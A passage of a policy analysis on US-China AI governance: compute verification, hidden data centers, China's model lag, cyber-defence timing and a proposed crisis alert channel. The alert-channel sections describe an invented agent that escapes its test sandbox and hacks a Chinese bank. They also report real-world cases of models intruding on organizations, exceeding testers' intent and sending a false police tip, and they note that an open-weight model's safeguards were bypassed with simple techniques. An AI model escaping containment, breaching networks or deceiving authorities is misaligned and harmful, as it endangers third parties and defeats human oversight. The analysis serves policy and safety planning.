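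Meters built into the chips would give the fullest account, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Harack and colleagues also point out that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia's meters and the United States Huawei's. They think engineers could produce separate monitoring devices within months, using simpler components that both sides could examine.

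Few people work on verification. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers who do. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a December survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded that the tools were not ready to use and that a pause agreed now would probably mean shutting data centers down. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't determine. Better tools would make an agreement much cheaper, since developers could keep serving customers while it was in force.

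### Finding hidden data centers

Monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others probably have traceable owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million could remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has traced only 15% of all frontier AI chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites.

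New chips are easier to track because a handful of companies make the essential parts and equipment. But China is building up its own chip industry, and it would have to open its chip factories to inspectors as well.

Observers can identify large data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier recognized every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller sites. The table shows what an observer could see at each site, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the site would need to break two possible limits. Two of the proposals they reviewed set the limit at 10²⁷ operations.

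| Hidden H100s | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | An enormous site that is difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hotel or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-meter shipping container | 4 months | 320 years |

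These times assume the chips run at full speed, so real training would take longer. Even so, a site that looks like a supermarket could break the stricter limit within weeks, while only a very large site could break the looser one within a year. Governments could enforce the looser limit much more reliably, but it would allow far more capable models. As algorithms improved, governments would have to lower whichever limit they chose, and smaller hidden sites could then break it.

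The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a state trying to hide a site could disguise its cooling and power supply, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s with full confidence.

Informers could help, because a large secret project needs many staff. If 500 people knew about one and each independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 92%. But a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

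### Two versions of the race

Whether imperfect checks are good enough depends on what a country gains by cheating. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back on frontier development or press on. In each pair of payoffs, the American one comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
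| **United States presses on** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Washington thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back gives the United States 4p on average, while pressing on gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. In this game, both countries want to cooperate, and the obstacle is each one's doubt about the other. Inspections, or even frank conversations between experts, could help by reducing that doubt.

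Now suppose that pressing on alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Pressing on then gives 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Washington would press on even if it were certain that China would hold back, and China would reason the same way, so trust would not stop either of them. Both would end up with 2 although they could have had 4, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

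Much of the disagreement about talks comes from different assumptions about what each country would gain or lose by racing or cooperating. Scher and colleagues believe that a country which races ahead alone will probably lose control of what it builds, so winning is worth little. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race implies that winning is worth a great deal. The R Street Institute also assumes that whoever breaks an agreement gains an edge. Kapoor and Narayanan would question how bad the outcome would be if both countries press on, since they expect those with good defenses to cope well enough. Sheehan avoids the problem by choosing measures that benefit a country even if it adopts them alone.

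The two countries may also value the outcomes differently. Salib (2026) says in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If mutual restraint were worth only 2.5 to China, it would press on even in the first game, where pressing on alone is worth 3. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. In the second game, a penalty of 2 for pressing on alone would cut the reward from 5 to 3 and make that game the same as the first.

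Verification can have a similar effect if it works quickly. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of catching the other early enough to press on too, in which case both get 2. In the second game, pressing on while the other holds back then yields 3.5 on average instead of 5, and holding back while the other presses on yields 1 instead of 0. Holding back is again the better choice when p is above two thirds. If the chance of early detection is 90%, p needs to be only about 11%. If the chance of early detection is one third or less, holding back is never better.

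Checks can be imperfect, then, but they have to catch cheating in time. For example, inspectors using satellite images would need to find a secret data center before the model trained there is finished.

### Three historical comparisons

#### The Washington Naval Treaty

R Street uses two treaties to argue against limits on AI. The first is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and then built freely, while the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. R Street concludes that the treaty favored the country willing to leave it, and adds that AI has no equivalent of tonnage to cap.

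Training compute is a rough equivalent of warship tonnage, which was itself a rough measure of naval power. The Washington Naval Treaty limited tonnage but let the United States and Japan convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the Second World War. A cap on compute would similarly push developers toward better algorithms.

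The comparison is weaker when a country leaves the agreement. The treaty required two years' notice, and battleships take years to build, so the other navies had time to respond. A country that left an AI agreement with its data centers intact could train a new model within months, so its rivals would have much less warning.

#### The Biological Weapons Convention

R Street's other example is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

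The convention provided for no routine inspections, and it shows what can happen to a promise that nobody checks. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the reported understanding on military AI have the same weakness. As in biology, a small team can do some AI work in an ordinary building, such as improving an algorithm or removing the safeguards from an open-weight model. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. The case is therefore good evidence against unverified promises and limits on small-scale research, but it offers little evidence either way about inspected limits on very large training runs.

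The United States also lost less than R Street's account suggests. It had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because it saw little military use for them. In the game, holding back alone was therefore worth more than 0 to the United States, but few American officials think the same is true of AI.

#### Nuclear safeguards

Supporters of verification prefer the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It combines accounts of declared material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Chips suit this approach fairly well, because few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse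 than those governments managed in nuclear arms control.

But an owner can switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work in seconds, and can copy a finished model, neither of which is possible with uranium. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War while visiting its declared sites. Governments later gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity. AI inspectors would probably need similar powers from the start, because a hidden site can be so small.

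The agency's full safeguards apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China are recognized nuclear powers and accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, so neither has experienced the scrutiny an AI treaty would require.

American and Soviet arms control is a closer match. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the two sides were kept from a complete ban on nuclear tests only by the number of inspections to allow each year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. By 1987 they had better methods. The treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles let inspectors live beside each other's missile plants and check what came out of the gates. The network devices now under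 study would do much the same for a data center, by recording what passes in and out without a permanent team of foreign experts inside.

### Evidence that would settle the disputes

The two governments could run an experiment to measure how much an exchange leaks. American and Chinese laboratories would test the same open-weight model and swap reports that followed the rules in the first table. Each government would then give the other side's reports to one of its two equally skilled test teams. If that team got much better performance out of a dangerous model than the other team did, the exchange would have leaked elicitation techniques. If it only designed better trials, critics would have less to fear. The teams would have to be large enough to detect a modest difference. The governments would also have to agree beforehand to compare results, because each would otherwise learn only what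 it had gained.

Verification methods need to be tested against people who are trying to cheat. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan in which the company builds the equipment and an independent institute attacks it, using methods the company doesn't see in advance. The targets include an error of at most 10% when estimating computing work from power use, and the plan calls for publishing failures as well as successes. Lucid sells such technology, so the institute's independence is essential.

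A US-China pilot would also have to measure speed and false alarms. If inspectors checked 200 data centers every month and wrongly accused 1% of them each time, they would make 24 false accusations a year, any of which could wreck an agreement. Chinese and Western scholars have begun to discuss such problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) considers how to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check, and how to develop tools that both countries trust. The two countries could start with a small cluster of older chips in a third country, where an American team would try to hide a training run from Chinese inspectors, and then the teams would swap roles.

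## How far China lags and what a lead is worth

How far Chinese models trail American ones affects both whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead and how long defenders have to fix their software. Estimates of the gap made in 2026 range from two to ten months.

### How people measure the lag

The usual method is to take the best model from the group that is behind, find when a leading model first scored as well, and count the days since then. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a combined index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model,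 so it is shortest on release day.

McGuire gives no source for his figure of eight months, but it matches one that the Commerce Department's testing center, then known as CAISI, published on May 1. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and analyzed the results with a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

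chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

Other researchers have measured the lag with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), both cover an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's hacking index to assess Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives results from a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. *How far behind are open models* measures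 how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | Open with closed models, general index | 4 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | July | Two Chinese open models with closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
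| Mozilla | September | Open with closed models, task length | 4.4 |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with public closed models, general index | 3 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | Open with closed models, 17 benchmarks | 8–10 on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |

### Why the estimates differ

McGuire estimates how far China lags, while most of the other figures estimate how far open-weight models lag. The two lags are close at the moment because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How far behind are open models* reports similar results when it counts only Chinese open models. But a Chinese company could have a better model that it hasn't released, and neither kind of estimate would include it.

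The choice of benchmark makes a bigger difference. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, compared with eight in CAISI's evaluation. Developers may train on material that resembles public tests, deliberately or not, which would explain why open models do worse on private ones. Other errors can make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may slightly degrade their performance, and some American developers have had access to parts of supposedly private tests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on its own servers, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Its estimate for the spring is therefore better than DeepSeek's, even though it comes from a rival government. If Raschka's index overstates open models' performance as much as public benchmarks do, his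 three months would be closer to six.

The lag also varies by skill. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But it scored 32.2% in a British-American study of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore not rely on a general index.

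China's true lag is longer than public release dates show, because labs use models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24. The company announced it on April 7 and first released a model of that class to the public on June 9. The Chinese company Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similarly good at building exploits, in late August. If the two models are equal, the lag was six months from when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, just under five from the announcement, or less than three from the public release.

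Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's answers, may make a lag look shorter than it is, because the resulting model can do well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. Relying on distillation would also make the lag depend on continued access to American models. Analysts disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that their ability to keep pace is "really not a distillation story". If so, cutting off their access would lengthen the lag only a little.

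It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On the 17 benchmarks, it was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. On hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on December 3, but it also warned that the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. By Raschka's measure, published on December 3, the gap was still three months.

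### Computing power

McGuire wrote that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's. The two figures are compatible, since Nvidia is only one of the American chip designers.

But domestic production understates the computing power Chinese developers can use, because they also import chips and rent them abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. China's share does not include the chips it rents abroad. In October, the Russian technology site ServerNews cited an estimate that Chinese users' remote access to foreign data centers was equivalent to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026 and would reach 2.8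 million by the end of 2027. The United States tightened its limits on such rentals the following month, so the 2027 figure may now be too high.

China is also short of very large AI data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect the Chinese site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

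These gaps are much wider than the lag in models. New computing capacity worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries' totals grew at that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power would be about two years behind (ln 7 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.1). Chinese models are well under a year behind, so their developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways. They can learn from published research, use more efficient methods, distill American models, or put a larger share of their chips into a few important projects, and chip controls leave most of these options open.

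### Could tighter controls stretch the lead to 18 months?

McGuire doesn't explain how he arrived at his forecast of 18 to 24 months, so the best test of it is what happens to the lead as controls tighten, and the November measures are a partial test. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes how the government and American AI companies acted that month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at once, and reports the lead growing from between three and six months to nine, half of McGuire's lower figure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months, but as an upper limit. The two articles appeared two days apart and may draw on the same estimate.

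McGuire could reply that these measures fall short of his full policy and that controls take effect slowly, because developers can keep using the chips they already have and only need more chips for each new generation of models. Somala and Bye support him on this point, since they think export controls block Huawei's most important ways of expanding and make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

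However, the starting point is now less favorable to him. If the lag is currently three months and Chinese developers advance at half the American speed from now on, the lag will reach nine months in December 2027 and won't reach 18 months until June 2029.

American open-weight models are another obstacle, and McGuire's essay doesn't mention them. On December 1, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier, and anyone in China can download it. As long as American companies keep publishing models only six months behind the frontier, Chinese users can run those models even if Chinese developers fall 18 months behind. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights this summer and decided against it.

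A US lead of about nine months looks plausible in 2027. An 18-month lead would probably require the US government to restrict open-weight releases of American models as well as China's access to chips, and to keep both restrictions in place for years.

### What the time buys

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for Project Glasswing, which gave defenders several months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out.

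A simple model shows how much the length of the lag matters. Suppose defenders start work when a new hacking ability appears and halve the number of unpatched systems every h months. After a lag of t months, the share still exposed is:

0.5^(t/h)

The table uses invented repair speeds.

| Lag | Halving every 3 months | Halving every 6 months | Halving every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 71% | 94% |
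| 7 months | 20% | 45% | 87% |
| 9 months | 13% | 35% | 84% |
| 18 months | 2% | 13% | 71% |

At the fastest patching speed, half of all systems would still be unpatched after the three-month lead Raschka estimates, compared with a fifth after Epoch AI's seven months. Only the ratio of the lead (t) to the time needed to patch half the systems (h) matters, so patching twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the lead.

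The model is optimistic in several ways. Some devices never get patches, and if they make up 10% of the total, even an 18-month lag leaves 11% exposed. Most defenders also don't have the best AI model from the first day. And publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome. Where it works, systems are at greater risk between the publication of a fix and its installation.

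Defenders need time to prepare again with each new frontier model, because it may find flaws that the last one missed.

#### Why biology is different

Protection against a new pathogen depends on vaccines, stockpiles, hospital capacity and laws on DNA screening, most of which take years, unlike a software patch. The last column of the table roughly represents defenses this slow. In it, stretching the lag from 3 months to 18 reduces exposure only from 94% to 71%. Some biological defenses also arrive all at once. A screening law does nothing until it takes effect, so a lead that ends a month before then provides almost no protection.

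The lag may also be short in biology. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. A lead of any likely length would therefore do little for biosecurity unless governments used the time to pass laws and build defenses that they need anyway.

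### Open release matters more than nationality

Criminals and terrorists no longer have to wait for a dangerous capability once someone publishes the weights of a model that has it, wherever the developer is based. A developer in either country could withdraw a closed model as good as Mythos Preview, but could not recall open weights of the same ability.

The decision to publish a model's weights can therefore matter as much as years of export controls. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws and delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If defenders halve the number of exposed systems every three months, a two-week delay cuts that number by about 10%, while a six-month delay would have cut it by 75%.

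The safeguards didn't make up for the short delay. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. The model refused overtly malicious requests but never refused exploit-development requests that looked like ordinary technical work.

Nationality matters more when the threat is the Chinese state. Chinese intelligence agencies could use unpublished models, which no public estimate of the lag covers. A longer American lead could help against these agencies even if it did nothing about criminals.

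### Does a lead make anyone safer?

A lead improves safety only if developers use it to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to be first encourages both countries to cut corners. They add that nobody can count AI abilities as inspectors count missiles, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead and by how much. Estimates of China's lag range from two to ten months, so an American official who opposes a pause can cite Kimi's lag at release, while one who supports a pause can cite the private benchmarks.

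People draw opposite conclusions from both long and short leads. The table sets out what would support each one.

| Inference | What would support it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A long lead buys time for safety work | Developers hold models back for longer as the lead grows | Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale while it was ahead |
| A long lead encourages risk-taking | Tests get shorter as the lead grows, or Chinese developers drop precautions to catch up | No clear case |
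| A short lead makes cooperation urgent | Talks advance after Chinese models close the gap | Weak: the talks revived after an American advance, and Bessent said they were possible because China was behind |
| A short lead makes each side less willing to pause | Officials or companies cite a rival's progress when they refuse to delay | Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't |

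The evidence is thin, but it fits the first and last inferences best. OpenAI's two pauses show that a short lead doesn't rule out every delay, though neither lasted more than two weeks and both followed accidents. If the November controls widen the lag in 2027, we can test the first inference more fairly. It implies that American developers would then spend longer on safety work before releasing their most dangerous models. If they release them just as quickly, they will have used the extra months to stay ahead.

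## Whether an alert channel would work in a crisis

An accident at a laboratory in one country could damage computers in the other within hours, however large the American lead is. Trump and Xi agreed in September on an alert channel for emergencies of this kind. Whether it would help depends on whether anyone would answer and on details that neither government has published.

### What the two governments have said

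Officials have described the channel only in outline. Bessent first proposed it for incidents that could affect national security, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). The September documents refer to AI incidents in general. By November, Bessent was talking about "serious" incidents and swift notice. Nobody has said how many hours "swift" means, or what a government must do when it receives a warning.

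Neither side has said who would staff the channel. The best clue is in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reported China's commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Trade negotiators don't normally have network engineers on duty at night, so the channel would need its own staff. The two militaries have a separate telephone link, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would speed up work on crisis communications. Officials will therefore have to decide which line to use when they don't yet know whether an intrusion is military.

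Companies will usually hold the best evidence, but they have no published role. Some American developers already share threat information with each other through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

### An invented incident

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent's hacking ability. The agent escapes from the test environment and breaks into a large Chinese bank to use its computers.

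Similar incidents have already happened. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists three organizations that Anthropic's models compromised in July. It also mentions safety tests in which Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went beyond what the testers intended. Beijing may therefore have to send warnings as well as receive them. EconoTimes reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

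The bank will probably notice the attack before the laboratory does, as Hugging Face did in July. Beijing could then know that someone is attacking a bank while Washington knows nothing and has no warning to send. Each government should therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as to send warnings. Beijing would send the time of the intrusion and the internet addresses involved, and ask whether any American developer recognized them. To answer, Washington would need a named contact, reachable at night, at every frontier developer.

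The bank's investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in a third country, and from there to the United States. They may work out that the intruder is an AI agent, but that doesn't rule out an American intelligence agency using the same model. The laboratory can help by sharing its logs in a format agreed in advance. If the logs match the bank's private records second by second, China can be fairly sure that the agent came from the laboratory, but it still has to take the Americans' word that the intrusion was an accident.

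**The decision to warn.** Once a laboratory concludes that its agent has entered a foreign network, its lawyers worry about liability, officials worry about revealing what an unreleased model can do, and everyone wants to wait for more facts. A deadline would help, such as six hours from that conclusion, and the first notice could be marked as provisional. Existing laws offer only partial models. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, far too slow here. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Washington and Beijing could agree without much difficulty that a warning is not an admission of wrongdoing either.

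An email saying that an American AI has broken into a Chinese bank would look like a hoax. An AI agent could even have sent it, since Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. To authenticate alerts, the two governments would need a dedicated line, with encryption keys that officials hand over in person. AI can imitate a familiar voice, so a confirming phone call should also include a code.

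**The Chinese response.** The officer on duty in Beijing now has a genuine warning but may have no authority to reply. While the message moves up the hierarchy, another agency could be preparing to retaliate. The remedy is a standard first reply that needs no political approval and confirms only that the message arrived and who has it. The technical staff could then start on steps agreed beforehand. The laboratory would already have shut down the agent on its own computers, but copies might still be running inside the bank, and the laboratory knows best how to recognize them.

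After the emergency, the laboratory has little reason to tell a foreign government what went wrong. Its first repair may also not be enough, as OpenAI discovered in September. The two sides could require a written explanation within 30 days and then hold a joint review of the kind Godek and Elmgren propose.

Rehearsing the whole sequence twice a year would expose simple faults, such as a contact who has changed jobs, before they mattered.

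### How serious is serious?

Defining a serious incident is hard even within a single legal system, and it would be harder for two rival governments. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticizes the European law for its vague definition and questions how different people could apply the threshold uniformly.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI developers record 1,000 incidents a year, of which five are serious. A reporting rule that catches 90% of the serious incidents and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about 24 alerts a year on average, of which four or five would be justified and about 20 unnecessary. The table compares this rule with a broader and a narrower one.

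| Rule | Serious incidents caught | Other incidents wrongly flagged | Alerts per year | Share of alerts that are serious | Serious incidents missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 98% | 10% | 104 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 24 | 18% | 0.5 |
| Narrow | 60% | 0.2% | 5 | 60% | 2 |

Serious incidents are so rare that even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. A technical desk could manage two alerts a month, but senior officials who received them would soon stop treating them as urgent. The narrow rule avoids this problem but misses two of the five incidents that the channel exists for.

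Screening in two steps would work better. Technical staff on both sides would see all 24 alerts under the middle rule and pass on only those that still looked serious after a few hours. If they kept 95% of the serious ones and dismissed 90% of the others, senior officials would receive about six alerts a year, four of them serious. But with more alerts, each government tells its rival about more of its own companies' failures, so both will be tempted to choose the narrow rule.

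The severity scale should be based on facts that a duty officer can establish quickly. An agent that has left its test environment but harmed nobody abroad might be level one, which needs no alert. Level two could cover any entry into a private network in the other country. Level three could cover any entry into a bank, power grid, hospital or government system there, or any agent its developer can't stop. The intrusion into the invented bank would be level three even if the agent did no damage.

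A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a useful precedent for the wording. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Because the promise covered unexplained incidents, a government could send a warning before it knew the cause.

### Earlier hotlines and incident agreements

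The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the new channel to a nuclear hotline. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published two years before the governments agreed to one, also drew ideas from the past.

The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 solved a technical problem, slow communication. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach American leaders in readable form. The hotline carried text by teletype, not speech, and operators tested it every hour. Its first major use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were going to help. An AI alert would have to do something similar, explaining an alarming event before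 the other side misreads it. But in 1967 both leaders wanted to avoid a clash and were willing to use the line.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing one another, and some had collided. The agreement banned mock attacks, among other things, and set out how crews should signal their intentions. The two navies exchanged reports through their attachés and met regularly to go over what had happened. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the agreement outlasted the Cold War. Much of this success came from the rules of conduct, which the AI channel doesn't have. China would learn through the channel that an American agent had entered a bank, but nothing in the September agreement requires the laboratory to keep its next agent off the internet.

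The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, call it "patchy" and recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

| Crisis | Lines available | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | Hotline between the presidents, set up in 1998 | President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for almost a week | Political: anger in China, and disbelief that the bombing was an accident |
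| A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collide, April 2001 | The same hotline and a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea | American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone; China held the crew for 11 days | Mostly political; Chinese officials also waited for instructions |
| The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Defense telephone link, set up in 2008 | China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart | Political: protest at the shootdown |

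None of these failures came from a broken line, so better equipment would not have prevented them. Belgrade is the most relevant case, because the United States said it had bombed the Chinese embassy by accident and China didn't believe it. The owner of a stray object may also keep quiet. China publicly acknowledged the balloon only after the Pentagon had revealed it, and said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course.

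Careful design can help a little when the two governments stop talking. A leader can refuse a phone call, but a written message still arrives, and a technician can act on a list of internet addresses without waiting for the leaders to speak. Godek and Elmgren's proposal is modeled on the 1998 agreement on safety at sea, which has a mixed record. China called off the agreement's meetings, among others, over Taiwan in 2022, when the risk of an incident was high. They resumed in 2024.

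### Reasons to start here

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US-China mechanism designed specifically for AI crises. Sun thinks the two countries don't need to trust each other first, because the channel rests on vulnerabilities they share. Sun wants named contacts, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents, so that the two sides can clarify facts and intentions early, when a miscalculation is most dangerous.

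*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper from the American nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. The history supports this. The operators of the 1963 hotline had practiced for almost four years before its first serious test, while Chinese and American officials in 2001 had little practice.

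The channel also requires less of each country than the other proposals do. It needs no inspections, places no limit on either country's models and reveals little beyond the incident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that it was easily within reach as a confidence-building measure.

### Silence, false reassurance and missing companies

However, Harjani doubted that the two governments would use the channel effectively, and pointed out that private companies had no part in it. The second gap is easier to fix because each government can require reports from its own developers without negotiating with the other. Until they do, officials might have nothing to send through the channel.

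Once the channel exists, silence could also become more dangerous. Suppose Chinese officials trace an intrusion to an American laboratory and think it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. They assume that an attacker would send no warning and that the Americans would report 90% of accidents within a day. If a day passes without a warning, they should lower the chance of an accident from 50% to about 9%. But if laboratories are slow to notice accidents and the Americans report only 30% of them within a day, the correct estimate is about 41%. Officials who overestimate how quickly accidents are reported could therefore mistake an accident for an attack.

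A government could also send a false warning. It could deliberately use an AI agent to hack a bank, get caught, and then report that the agent had acted on its own. Even if both countries' logs matched, they would not expose the lie, because they record what the agent did and not why someone launched it. Chinese officials have reason to be suspicious of such a report, since the US also called its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an accident. American officials would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning.

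Leaders might also treat the channel as proof that they have dealt with the danger, even though it does nothing to prevent accidents. A warning about a stolen model or a released pathogen could also come too late to stop the worst of the harm. Harjani expects the channel to have little effect on competition between the two countries.

### What the first year would show

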